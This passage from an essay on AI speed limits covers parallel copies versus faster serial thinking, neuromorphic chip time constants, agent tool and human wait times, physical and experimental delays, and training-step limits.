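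Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, using 350 tasks and five inexpensive models. In the parallel method, a model wrote three answers and chose one. In the sequential method, it criticised and revised its first answer. Both methods could use up to four times the tokens allowed for a single attempt, but revision cost about half as much in practice.

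The parallel method raised accuracy on mathematics by an average of 4.0 percentage points. Revision, which only two of the models could run, raised it by 0.8. Both methods reduced accuracy on multi-step tasks in simulated apps, where a model can't undo its actions. In those tasks, the copies compared plans and carried out only one, and many runs failed before carrying out any plan, so the result is weak evidence of how well a working team would do.

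The models often had more trouble choosing the right answer than producing it. On programming tasks, at least one of the three programs was correct in 457 of 500 cases, but the models submitted a correct one in only 376, often because they failed to return a usable choice. A simple rule that picked the program passing the most public test examples raised this to 453. Running many copies therefore helps most when their answers can be checked quickly and reliably.

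### Models that divide their own work

Some newer models identify which parts of an answer they can write at the same time. PASTA, a system described in Jin (2026), *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, trains a model to mark these parts as it writes. For a geometry question about a length, one thread works out the coordinates while another writes down the formula. The main thread waits for both and then finishes the answer. Jin found that the actual speed-up was close to what the marked dependencies would allow in theory. A related system writes a short plan in sequence and then fills in all the independent parts at once by diffusion.

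*ThreadWeaver* (2025) applies the same idea to long chains of reasoning by training a model to start separate threads and merge their results. *Parason* (2026) distinguishes two uses for such threads: splitting a problem into subtasks, which shortens the critical path, and trying several approaches at once, which uses more tokens to improve accuracy. During training, the model gets its main reward for a correct answer and loses some of it if its longest chain is too long.

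The critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, sets the minimum time needed to reach an answer, however many threads are added. Training can still help a model identify which steps are independent, or find a method with a shorter chain.

### A million slow copies or one fast mind

Suppose a task takes T tokens in total, and its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, takes C tokens. Copies working in parallel at ordinary speed can finish the task at most T/C times faster than one copy could. A single mind running s times faster will therefore finish before them whenever s is greater than T/C. Any time the copies spend communicating slows them further.

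For example, a project might take a million tokens, with 100,000 in its longest chain of dependent steps. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol at Standard speed, 54 tokens a second, would need over five hours. Unlimited copies at that speed would need at least 31 minutes. One copy in Ultrafast mode, at 750 tokens a second, would finish the whole project in 22 minutes.

A million ordinary copies can match one mind that is a million times faster only if the longest chain of steps that must be done in order is at most a millionth of the work. In a billion-token project, that is a thousand tokens. Reading a million unrelated documents might meet this condition, and so might testing a million independent designs. Few projects that develop a new idea would, although the copies could still finish many of them a hundred or a thousand times sooner than one copy could.

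Copies can also save time on work that looks sequential when one person does it. A mathematician may spend nine-tenths of a project trying approaches that fail, one after another. A team of copies could try them all at once and share what they found, which might cut the project to a tenth of its length. The copies would need to recognise a promising approach early, and some would duplicate one another's work. Such duplication is one reason growth models discount researchers who work in parallel.

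The successful line of reasoning still has to be worked through in order, because each step depends on the one before. A long proof or a detailed simulation may contain such a sequence, as may a theory whose later questions arise only from its earlier answers. If nobody can find a shorter route, a million copies of a mind will finish the sequence no sooner than one copy would, and only a mind that performs each step faster can finish it sooner.

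## Hardware and programs with a built-in pace

Running a program faster on ordinary digital hardware doesn't change its results. If a chip's clock rate doubles and its memory keeps up, the program produces the same answers in half the time.

This works because the results depend on the order of the steps, not on how long each one lasts. Between two ticks of the clock, signals pass through the chip's logic gates and settle. At the second tick, the chip stores the settled values. To work out (3 + 4) × 5, it might store 7 at one tick and 35 at the next, even if the ticks were a year apart. The ticks only have to be far enough apart for the signals to settle, because otherwise the chip stores wrong values.

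Running a program faster can change its behavior if it deals with outside events. Some early computer games moved every character one step each time the main loop ran, so they became unplayable on faster computers. Programs that divide their work among processors can also give slightly different results from run to run, because adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the last digit. In a language model, this could occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, but it wouldn't make a fast model reason differently from a slow one in any consistent way.

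### Speeding up a simulated brain

A digital simulation of a brain has the same freedom. A common simple model of a neuron is

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R × I(t)

where V is the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane, E is its resting voltage, I(t) is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ measures how quickly the neuron forgets an input. After a time τ, a disturbance has shrunk to 37 per cent of its original size. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V drops back.

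The computer calculates the neuron's voltage, V, perhaps every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. The neuron fires at the same simulated times whether each calculation takes a second or a microsecond.

A physical machine that obeys this equation can also run faster without behaving differently, as long as everything in it speeds up equally. If the time constant is divided by k and the input arrives k times faster, so that the current is I(kt), the voltage becomes V(kt), which is the same series of values at k times the speed. The equation still holds because the faster change in voltage exactly offsets the shorter time constant. With k = 1,000, two spikes that used to arrive 10 milliseconds apart arrive 10 microseconds apart. A neuron that receives both still adds them up in the same way, because the effect of the first also fades a thousand times faster.

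For a whole brain, signal delays, rates of learning and sensory input would all have to change by the same factor. A person emulated this way would notice nothing unusual until they looked at a clock in the outside world.

### Neurons made of circuits

In some brain-like (neuromorphic) chips, each neuron is an analog circuit. Its voltage rises and falls according to the same equation as the voltage in a biological neuron, so the chip doesn't need to calculate it. The pace of these circuits depends on their capacitors and transistors, not on a clock, so raising a clock rate can't speed them up.

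A capacitor stores the neuron's charge, and transistors let the charge leak away. The time constant is

τ = C / g

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the capacitor holds per volt) and g is the conductance (how easily the charge leaks out). A small capacitor with a large leak empties quickly and makes a fast neuron.

The best-known fast chips of this kind are the BrainScaleS systems from Heidelberg University. Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues (2019) explain in *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* that the designers chose circuit elements with shorter time constants than biology has. The neurons typically run 10,000 times faster than biological ones in the first generation and 1,000 times faster in the second. In *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017) used first-generation neurons with a time constant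 of two microseconds on the chip, equivalent to 20 milliseconds in biology.

In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a reduced model of a small piece of the brain's cortex, with 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million connections, on a first-generation wafer. The network went through more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes. This is the 10,000-fold speed-up that the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* estimates for transistors, but the network had only about a ten-millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

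The hardware ran its neurons 10,000 times faster than biological ones, but short runs were no faster overall. Loading the network took about a minute the first time. After that, changing the inputs and connection strengths and running ten seconds of biological time took about ten seconds. The neurons ran for only a millisecond of that, and setting up the hardware took the rest, so setup limited the overall speed, as Amdahl's law predicts.

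### How far the pace can be adjusted

Operators can change the pace of these circuits by adjusting the small control currents that set how quickly the capacitors leak. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues, 2014) gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 times biological speed for the first generation.

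For the second generation, the range follows from measurements of 128 neurons that Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022) reported in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*. A neuron in this design has three main time constants: one for the membrane, one for the synapses (the connections through which it receives spikes), and one for adaptation, which makes a neuron fire less readily after it has fired a lot. The table compares the measured ranges with values for a biological neuron. The first two biological values are those that Schmitt and colleagues used, and the 100 milliseconds for adaptation is an assumption.

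| Time constant | Biological neuron | Range on the chip | Possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | 20 ms | 0.6 to 915 µs | 22 to 33,000 |
| Synapses | 5 ms | 0.29 to 538 µs | 9 to 17,000 |
| Adaptation | 100 ms | 22 to 853 µs | 117 to 4,500 |

All three have to speed up by the same factor for the neuron to behave as before. Adaptation sets both the lower and upper limits on that factor, so this neuron could run between about 117 and 4,500 times faster than a biological one.

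In *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems*, Indiveri and Liu (2015) explain why the BrainScaleS circuits can't interact with the environment in real time. The designers ran the transistors at fairly high currents to make the neurons precise, and used small capacitors to fit as many neurons as possible on a wafer. Large currents empty small capacitors quickly, so the circuits can't reach the long time constants that real-time interaction requires.

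The second-generation capacitor has a capacitance of at most 2.47 picofarads. For a time constant of 20 microseconds, it has to leak about 12 nanoamperes when the voltage is a tenth of a volt from rest. For 20 milliseconds, the leak would have to be a thousand times smaller, about 12 picoamperes. Tiny currents are hard to control because no two transistors are exactly alike. *A Mixed-Signal Structured AdEx Neuron for Accelerated Neuromorphic Cores* (2018) reports that in tests of an earlier prototype, neurons differed more from one another at the small control currents needed for long time constants. The alternative to a smaller current is a capacitor a thousand times larger, which would leave room for far fewer neurons.

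### Chips built for real time

Other designers accepted those difficulties because they wanted a chip that could interact directly with the world. NeuroGrid, a Stanford system with a million neurons on 16 chips, runs its transistors at extremely small currents, which gives it time constants of tens of milliseconds. Researchers have used it to control robots. Indiveri and Liu stress that such a system cannot store signals for later. It processes each one as it arrives, so its circuits have to retain information for about as long as events in the world last.

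If NeuroGrid's neurons ran a thousand times faster, their response to the start of a spoken word would fade long before the word ended. BrainScaleS neurons have this problem with any live signal, and they can process a recording only if someone plays it a thousand or ten thousand times faster than normal.

Several digital chips also run in real time, but their pace is mostly a choice. IBM's TrueNorth updates its neurons every millisecond, using a 1 kHz clock. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, simulates neurons in software on ordinary processor cores, and Intel's Loihi is also digital. A TrueNorth chip with a faster clock would produce the same spikes sooner, provided its circuits could finish each step's work before the next tick. Speeding up an analog chip would require new control currents for every neuron and, beyond a certain range, new capacitors.

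### When only some parts speed up

A machine can behave differently when only some of its parts speed up. One example is learning on the BrainScaleS neuromorphic systems. In the first generation, fixed analog circuits handled learning, so it kept pace with the neurons but followed only one kind of rule. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes the second generation, which added small digital processors that can run any learning rule a programmer writes. These processors have their own clock, so they don't get faster when the neurons do.

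Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) ran into this limit in *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware*. They wanted to reproduce a theory of how a synapse turns a short-lived change into a lasting memory. An earlier software simulation of the theory used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds of biological time. On a chip running a thousand times faster than biology, that is 0.2 microseconds, or 80 ticks of a 400 MHz processor. The processor was too slow to measure the analog signals, solve several equations and update the synapse in that time.

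They found that the slower quantities didn't need such frequent updates. An analog circuit tracked the synapse's calcium level, which changes quickly with each spike. The processor sampled that level every 50 microseconds and used it to update the synapse's slowly changing strength. On average, the results closely matched a software simulation for four standard patterns of stimulation.

The learning rule gave distorted results if updates were more than 100 microseconds apart, which is 100 milliseconds of biological time. At 10,000 times biological speed, updates every 50 microseconds would have been 500 milliseconds apart in biological time, five times the limit. A processor that needed the full 50 microseconds for each update could therefore support neurons running at most 2,000 times faster than biology. The experiment also covered only one synapse, and a processor that updates thousands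 of them has less time for each.

The second example is signal delay. In the brain, a spike takes about a millisecond to travel 10 centimetres along the fastest fibres. A faithful copy running 10,000 times faster needs a delay of 0.1 microseconds for the same connection. If the chip's wiring takes 0.1 microseconds, the timing is right. But if an operator then raises the acceleration factor to 100,000, the wiring delay stays the same and now corresponds to 10 milliseconds in the brain. Spikes that should arrive together may arrive one after the other, and the receiving neuron may not fire.

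According to Petrovici and colleagues, the three most important distortions in the first-generation system are missing connections, random errors in connection strengths, and delays that users can't set. One of their test networks, which passes a volley of spikes from one group of neurons to the next, depends on precise timing. Atoui and colleagues had to leave out the delay between neurons because their chip's neuron circuits can't produce it. This made little difference to a single synapse, but it could matter much more in a large network.

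### Controllers trained at one rate

Training can give a digital program a fixed pace. A robot's controller usually reads its sensors and chooses an action at regular intervals, such as ten times a second (10 Hz). Developers often train it in a simulator that also advances in fixed steps. According to *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021), the steps in one popular set of simulated tasks range from 8 milliseconds for a hopping robot to 50 milliseconds for a double pendulum. Real robots often need faster control. *ACERAC* (2021) gives rates of 20 to 60 Hz for typical training simulations and 200 to 500 Hz for real robots, with some as high as 1,000 Hz.

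Running a trained controller at a higher rate can change the effects of its actions. Suppose a car's controller learned at 10 Hz that a certain situation calls for five braking actions in a row. At 10 Hz, those actions last half a second. If braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car loses 4 metres per second. At 100 Hz, the same five actions last a twentieth of a second and slow the car by only 0.4 metres per second. *Deployable Reinforcement Learning with Variable Control Rate* (2024) warns that the same actions lead to considerably different outcomes at different control rates.

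A controller that responds only to the current situation is much less vulnerable, because it will brake again if the car is still going too fast. This may be why *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) found that changing the time step after training made little difference to its controllers. The danger is greater for controllers that plan several actions ahead or estimate speed from two successive readings. An object moving at one metre a second shifts 5 centimetres between readings at 20 Hz, but only half a centimetre at 200 Hz. A controller that learned to estimate speed at 20 Hz would therefore estimate a tenth of the object's real speed when run at 200 Hz.

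Retraining at the higher rate solves this, but it can be difficult. A widely used method called Q-learning estimates how good the result of each possible action is. As the steps get shorter, each action has less time to affect anything, so the estimates become almost equal and the method can't tell which action is best. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) found in experiments that standard versions performed worse with short steps, while a modified version was affected much less. The simplest solution is to keep the controller at its old rate. A faster chip then finishes each decision sooner and sits idle until the next one is due.

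### Speech in frames

Speech models have a similar fixed rate. Moshi, a conversational model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, divides sound into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 a second. The model listens and speaks at the same time, and its main network runs once per frame.

A faster chip can't raise this rate in a live conversation, because the next 80 milliseconds of the other person's speech take 80 milliseconds to arrive. If the chip processes a frame in 8 milliseconds, it is idle for the other 72. The model also makes only 12.5 passes through its main network per second of conversation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol at Standard speed writes 54 tokens per second. Giving such a model more time to think requires a design change, such as adding a second model that reasons in text between frames.

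The frame rate doesn't limit how fast a model can process recordings. Each frame covers 80 milliseconds of sound, however long the computer takes to process it. An hour of speech is 45,000 frames, so a computer that handles 1,000 frames a second can process it in 45 seconds. But if the sound were sped up tenfold, each frame would contain ten times as much speech as the frames the model learned from, and the model would probably recognize none of it.

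### Mortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested a more radical departure from ordinary computing, called mortal computation, in which the learned values are useful only for one particular piece of hardware. In a passage quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), he says the computation "dies with the hardware". He calls ordinary digital computation immortal because a model's weights are a list of numbers that work on any suitable machine, so its knowledge survives if one machine breaks.

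This can happen when a system learns to use the quirks of its own circuits, which may make it more efficient. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) argues that learning methods that only run a network forwards would suit analog hardware, because they avoid the conversion between analog and digital signals that the usual training method requires.

BrainScaleS is partly mortal, in that a network trained on one wafer is fitted to that wafer. Schmitt and colleagues trained a small network in software to recognise five handwritten digits, then transferred its weights to a wafer. Even after calibration, the time constants varied by about 10 per cent from neuron to neuron, so they continued the training with the network running on the wafer. After several tens of rounds, it was almost as accurate as the software version. The final weights suited that wafer's particular errors, which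 would be different on another wafer.

The weights are digital, however, so an operator can read them and load them onto another chip as a starting point. Müller, Arnold and colleagues (2022) report in *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* that second-generation chips can calibrate their own neurons in about half a minute, even in a system with many chips. The activity on a chip is harder to preserve, because an operator can't pause or exactly repeat a run, as they could with a digital mind.

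If a system were fully mortal, nobody could copy its weights. It could still pass on its knowledge by distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an old one. *Noisy Machines* (2020) found that distillation helped transfer knowledge from an ordinary network to one with random errors like those of analog hardware. But distillation takes much longer than copying a file. If it took ten hours, a million devices could learn from the same teacher's outputs at the same time, but each would need its own ten hours of training, whereas a digital model needs to be trained only once.

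A mortal mind would also be hard to speed up. Its owner could adjust the control currents within the range its circuits allow, but any change might disturb the hardware quirks the mind had learned to rely on. Moving it to faster hardware would mean teaching a new device from the beginning. That device could learn only as fast as its teacher produced examples, unless someone had recorded them beforehand.

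### Which of these limits affect today's leading systems

The leading language models run on clocked digital chips, so they have no built-in pace of this kind. The same weights can run at very different speeds, as they do in OpenAI's Standard and Ultrafast services. Even the Taalas chip is digital, though its weights are part of its circuits, and the company can manufacture any number of identical copies.

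Fixed frame and control rates affect current AI systems mainly when those systems talk to people or move machines. For example, a language model that gives instructions to a robot can plan as fast as its hardware allows, but a separate controller moves the robot's joints at the rate used in the controller's training.

Analog time constants and mortal computation would matter only if developers moved to a different kind of hardware, perhaps to save energy. They would then lose much of their ability to copy a trained system easily, pause it and move it to a faster machine. A company that wanted to run millions of copies of one AI would have a strong reason to keep it digital, even if that used more electricity.

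## Waiting for tools, people and the physical world

Although language models have no built-in pace, much of their work depends on measurements, test results and replies from people, which take as long for a fast model as for a slow one.

### Sensing, moving and sending messages

Sandberg explains why faster sensors get noisier readings. If light arrives with intensity I and a camera takes f samples a second, each sample receives I/f. Photons arrive at random, so the number in a sample typically varies by its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons per sample at 100 samples a second therefore varies by 100 photons, or 1 per cent. At 100,000 samples a second, each sample gets about ten photons and varies by 32 per cent. At 100 million, 99 samples in 100 contain no photons.

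A program can add up a thousand noisy camera samples to get a clean reading, but collecting them takes as long as collecting one slow sample. The alternative is to give the camera a thousand times as much light, with either a lens 32 times as wide or a scene a thousand times as bright.

Moving things takes time too. An actuator is a part that turns a command into movement, such as the motor in a robot's arm. Sandberg's estimate of the wait for its response, counted in processor cycles, comes to

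cycles = (2/v + K) × L × f

where L is the actuator's size, v is the speed of the signals, K is its sluggishness in seconds per metre, and f is now the processor's clock rate. (The printed formula divides by f, but a faster processor goes through more cycles during the same wait.) If an arm one metre long takes half a second to respond, a 1 GHz processor waits 500 million cycles, of which the signals account for only about ten. At 2 GHz, it waits a billion. A model writing 750 tokens a second could write 375 tokens in that half-second. An actuator a millimetre long with the same sluggishness per metre would respond in half a millisecond, less time than the model needs for one token.

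Better equipment can do little to shorten the wait for distant messages, which already travel close to the speed of light. London and New York are about 5,570 kilometres apart, so a message and its reply take 53 milliseconds in a straight optical fibre. GPT-5.6 Sol could write about 40 tokens in that time at its Ultrafast speed of 750 a second, or three at its Standard speed of 54. Real cables are longer, and the equipment along them adds delay. Even a radio signal following the Earth's surface at the full speed of light would take 37 milliseconds for the round trip, in which the model could write 28 tokens at its Ultrafast speed.

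A single query to a database across the Atlantic delays an AI only briefly, for about the time it takes to generate 40 tokens, but a hundred queries in a row take more than five seconds, enough time for 4,000 tokens. Moving the database closer or sending several queries at once shortens the wait. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting delays by a factor of up to 4.5 by placing the parts of an AI system according to how they communicate.

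### How AI agents spend their time

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool, then stops until the tool finishes, because its next tokens depend on the result. The program adds the result to the text and the model continues. *SPORK* (2026), a proposal for speeding up this loop, reports that on a benchmark of difficult web searches the median tool call took 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5 per cent took 70 seconds or more. A model running at 750 tokens a second could generate about 900 tokens in 1.2 seconds and about 52,000 in 70 seconds.

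Several 2026 papers timed agents. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues) recorded 144 runs of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on software tasks. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues) ran the same agent on five benchmarks, using two open models of about 30 billion weights on a pair of H100s. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues) gave agents four tasks from astronomy and genetics, most of which required getting a specialist scientific model working. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* and *TomasuLLM* both included Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

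The best data on everyday use come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected logs from 43 developers. The logs cover about 4,300 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026.

| Source | Work | Share of time spent running tools |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Data analysis, research and coding benchmarks | 2–29% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Software tasks | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for starting up |
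| *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* | Several benchmarks and agent programs | 13–48% |
| *SPORK* | Business databases and web research | 16–37% |
| *TomasuLLM* | Two coding and command-line benchmarks | 35–40% |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Scientific tasks | 54–73% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' own requests | 60% |

The share of time spent on tools varies partly because the tasks differ. Wiedmann and colleagues' agents, for example, sometimes had to train a specialist model, which counted as tool time. The share also depends on how fast the language model runs. On Terminal-Bench, tools took at most 18 per cent of the time in Yuan and colleagues' tests, 40 per cent in *TomasuLLM*, and up to 48 per cent in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*. One of Yuan and colleagues' models wrote only about 30 tokens a second on this benchmark.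 If a model at that speed spent 18 per cent of its time on tools, speeding it up to 750 tokens a second would make the work about 4.8 times faster and raise the tools' share of the time to about 84 per cent.

In the developers' logs, an average request took 4.3 minutes, of which tools took 60 per cent and writing took 41 per cent, with a little overlap. By Amdahl's law, a model that wrote 14 times faster would complete the same requests only about 1.6 times faster overall. Most of the tool time came from a few slow calls, with the 4 per cent that lasted longer than a minute taking 85 per cent of it. The median request spent 29 seconds on writing and only 0.3 seconds on tools, so a faster model would finish most requests much sooner but help little with those with slow tool calls.

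People caused far longer delays. An average session lasted 8.2 hours, and the agent spent 92 per cent of that time waiting for the developer's next message. Much of this was time when developers had left sessions open overnight or for days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each gap at an hour, the developer's share fell to 64 per cent, while tools took 21 per cent and the model's writing took 15 per cent. Even then, an infinitely fast model would shorten the sessions by only 15 per cent. The median wait for a person was 1.4 minutes, long enough for a model to write 63,000 tokens at Ultrafast speed.

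### Ultrafast as a test of Amdahl's law

OpenAI's Ultrafast mode shows how changing only the token speed affects a whole task. OpenAI reports a speedup of up to 14 times for the tokens alone. Er reports a 5.6-fold gain on office tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, which Cerebras ran in Codex.

Suppose the tokens really came 14 times faster and everything else took as long as before. If p is the share of the original time that the model spent writing, Amdahl's law gives

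1/5.6 = (1 − p) + p/14

which makes p about 88 per cent. The other 12 per cent would be tools and other delays. In the Ultrafast run, they would account for 65 per cent of the time, and even infinitely fast tokens could not make the tasks more than 8.7 times faster.

However, the two ratios may not have the same baseline. The 14 is a maximum, and it compares Ultrafast with Standard. Er describes the slower system in the GDPval test only as GPT-5.6 Sol, without its service tier, and gives no token speeds for either run. The answer changes a great deal with the true ratio of token speeds:

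| How much faster the tokens came | Share of time left unchanged | Ceiling on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 14 times | 12% | 8.7 |
| 10 times | 9% | 11.5 |
| 8 times | 6% | 16 |
| 5.6 times | none | none |

The last row is possible. OpenAI's Fast mode runs at up to 2.5 times Standard speed, and 14 divided by 2.5 is 5.6. If Cerebras used Fast mode as its baseline, faster token generation alone would explain the whole result. The model may also have written different amounts in the two runs. When Zheng and colleagues had an agent do one software task three times, it took 222, 259 and 402 seconds. The GDPval result is good evidence that faster token generation can make office work finish several times sooner, but the 12 per cent and the ceiling of 8.7 hold only if the baselines match.

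### Faster tools and fewer interruptions

Engineers can shorten much of the time that agents spend on software tools. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, preparing the isolated environment and starting the agent took 31 to 48 per cent of the total time. An operator could avoid most of that delay by keeping environments ready, though these would occupy memory.

Running tests took the largest share of the time that the agents spent on shell commands, 73 per cent with one model and 45 per cent with the other. Suppose a program has 600 independent tests of one second each. They take ten minutes if run one after another, but one second on 600 processors. If one test takes 30 seconds, the whole set takes at least that long until someone rewrites that test. An AI could rewrite it itself, and its tools would then speed up along with its thinking. Rewriting stops helping when the remaining time is spent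 waiting for someone else's server, or running a long calculation that is already efficient, such as training another model.

Another method is to start a tool before the model calls it. *TomasuLLM* uses a small model to guess the next tool call and runs it early, much as speculative decoding guesses the next tokens. A correct guess shortens the wait for the result. Across 11 long coding runs, this made the agent 1.23 times faster on average, with individual runs ranging from 1.03 to 2.07 times. Where tools take 40 per cent of the time, even perfect guessing could make the agent at most 1.67 times faster, because the writing would still take the other 60 per cent of the original time.

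Agents can also reuse earlier results. In the records of one AI search service, Chang and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the distinct queries came up more than once and made up 67 per cent of all searches. Storing the answers saved 19 per cent of the total search time. But a stored answer doesn't help with a new question, and it goes out of date.

A developer can reduce an agent's wait for people by giving it larger tasks and letting it run commands without approval. In Codex's logs, tool calls lasted 418 hours, but the tools were running for only about 340 of them, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that waiting for people to approve commands explains part of the difference. Removing approvals also removes a chance to catch mistakes. Sandberg warns that as computers get faster, the gap between their speed and the speed of human control makes them harder to keep in check.

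### Cells, patients and factories

Some delays are so long that faster thinking hardly shortens them. The table lists typical durations and the number of tokens a model could write in each at 750 tokens a second. The last column shows how much thinking time would pass for a mind running a thousand times faster than a person.

| Process | Typical duration | Tokens | Thinking time at 1,000 times human speed |
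|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing bacteria double in number | 20 minutes | 900,000 | 2 weeks |
| Human cells in a dish double in number | 1 day | 65 million | 2.7 years |
| A factory makes an advanced chip | 3 months | 6 billion | 250 years |
| The last stage of a clinical trial | 1 to 4 years | 24 to 95 billion | 1,000 to 4,000 years |
| A company builds a new chip factory | about 3 years | 71 billion | 3,000 years |

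Growing a billion cells from one takes 30 doublings, which have to happen in sequence because each needs the cells from the one before. Bacteria can do it in ten hours, while human cells need about a month. A factory also has to make a chip in sequence, building it up in layers on a disc of silicon in around a thousand steps and finishing each layer before starting the next. Managers can let an urgent order skip the queues between machines, but the steps still take weeks.

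Clinical trials take a long time because diseases take a long time to develop. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks, doctors have to wait until enough patients have had one. The thinking can take very little time. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. If the design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days earlier.

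### Getting more from each experiment

A simulation can replace an experiment when scientists know the rules that govern the system and have enough computing power to run the calculation. Chip designers can simulate their circuits before manufacture because they have already measured how the transistors behave. If nobody has made such measurements, the simulation's results depend on its programmer's guesses.

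Simulations can also be slower than the events they describe. A simulation of the atoms in a protein usually advances about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, so a protein that folds in a millisecond takes 500 billion steps, one after another. If each step takes ten microseconds to compute, the simulation takes 58 days. A trained model may predict the final shape much sooner, but someone has to check its predictions against real proteins.

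More thinking helps most in choosing experiments, and choosing them well can save far more time than doing them quickly. If one of 1,024 substances causes a reaction, testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing half of the remaining substances together each time takes ten. In one of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks, agents had to estimate how far the light of distant galaxies had shifted towards red. Without guidance, about nine in ten of the finished runs failed to beat a trivial answer, and a longer time limit made the average score worse. When agents were given a full recipe, every finished run matched a specialist model, whether the limit was five minutes or twenty.

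Researchers can also pick something quicker to measure, such as blood pressure instead of heart attacks. This fails if the quick measurement doesn't predict the slower outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and a large trial then found that the drugs increased deaths.

Running experiments side by side saves time when none of them needs another's result. In the search among 1,024 substances, a researcher can give each substance a ten-digit binary number and make one mixture per digit, containing every substance that has a 1 in that place. All ten tests can then run at once, and the pattern of reactions gives the number of the right substance. But if each test is a culture that grows overnight, the answer still takes a night. And when the results of one round determine what to try next, the rounds have to run one after another.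 *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that adding AI agents to a team gave almost no speed-up on tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another. Even on highly parallel tasks, the teams' speed-up stayed well below the limit set by Amdahl's law.

A clinical trial can also finish sooner if it has more patients. Suppose it needs 300 heart attacks to give a clear answer, and 2 per cent of patients have one each year. The trial would take three years with 5,000 patients and one year with 15,000. Moderna's final-stage Covid-19 vaccine trial had about 30,000 volunteers during a pandemic, and it produced a result in under four months. But extra patients take time to recruit, and they don't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes three years to appear.

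Smaller instruments can speed up the experiment itself. A sugar molecule drifting through still water takes about a quarter of an hour to travel a millimetre but about a tenth of a second to travel a hundredth of a millimetre, because the time grows with the square of the distance. Chemists who run reactions in channels a hundred times narrower can therefore mix their ingredients about 10,000 times faster. The gain ends when mixing is no longer the slowest step. Cells in a tiny channel still need a day to divide, and a tiny sample gives off less light, so the sensor may have to collect light for longer to get a clear reading.

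## Training runs and experiments: how long a successor takes

An AI that does AI research also has to wait while its successor is trained. In each update step of a training run, the chips run a batch of text through the network, which predicts every next token, and compare the predictions with the real text. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which describes how a small change to each weight would affect the errors. The chips average their gradients, adjust the weights and begin the next step with the new weights.

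Because each step needs the weights from the step before, adding chips can't make training shorter than

training time = number of update steps × shortest possible time per step

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large recent model, trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million. That takes at least 350,000 steps, so a three-month run would allow 22 seconds per step.

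A three-month training run of 350,000 steps spends about 22 seconds on each step, but the shortest possible step is much shorter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, count two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, so a model with 100 layers needs 400 in sequence. They allow 9 microseconds for each, to cover the delays in starting it and in communicating between chips. A step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and 350,000 steps take at least 21 minutes. But doing three months of arithmetic in 21 minutes would take more than 6,000 times as many chips, even if each chip stayed as busy as before. The length of a present-day run therefore depends much more on how many chips a company has than on these delays.

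### The critical batch size

With more chips, a company can process a larger batch of text in each training step and so take fewer steps. This works up to a point because the gradient from one batch is only an estimate, much as a poll is an estimate of an election result. If the batch is small, doubling it makes each step almost twice as useful. Once the estimate is precise, more text hardly improves it. This shift happens at roughly the critical batch size.

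Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. It can be written in two parts:

steps needed = S × (1 + C/B)

tokens needed = D × (1 + B/C)

Here B is the batch size, C is the critical batch size, S is the smallest number of steps that could reach a given quality, and D is the smallest number of tokens that could reach it.

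| Batch size, compared with critical | Steps, compared with the minimum | Tokens, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Half | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Equal | 2 times | 2 times |
| Double | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Ten times | 1.1 times | 11 times |

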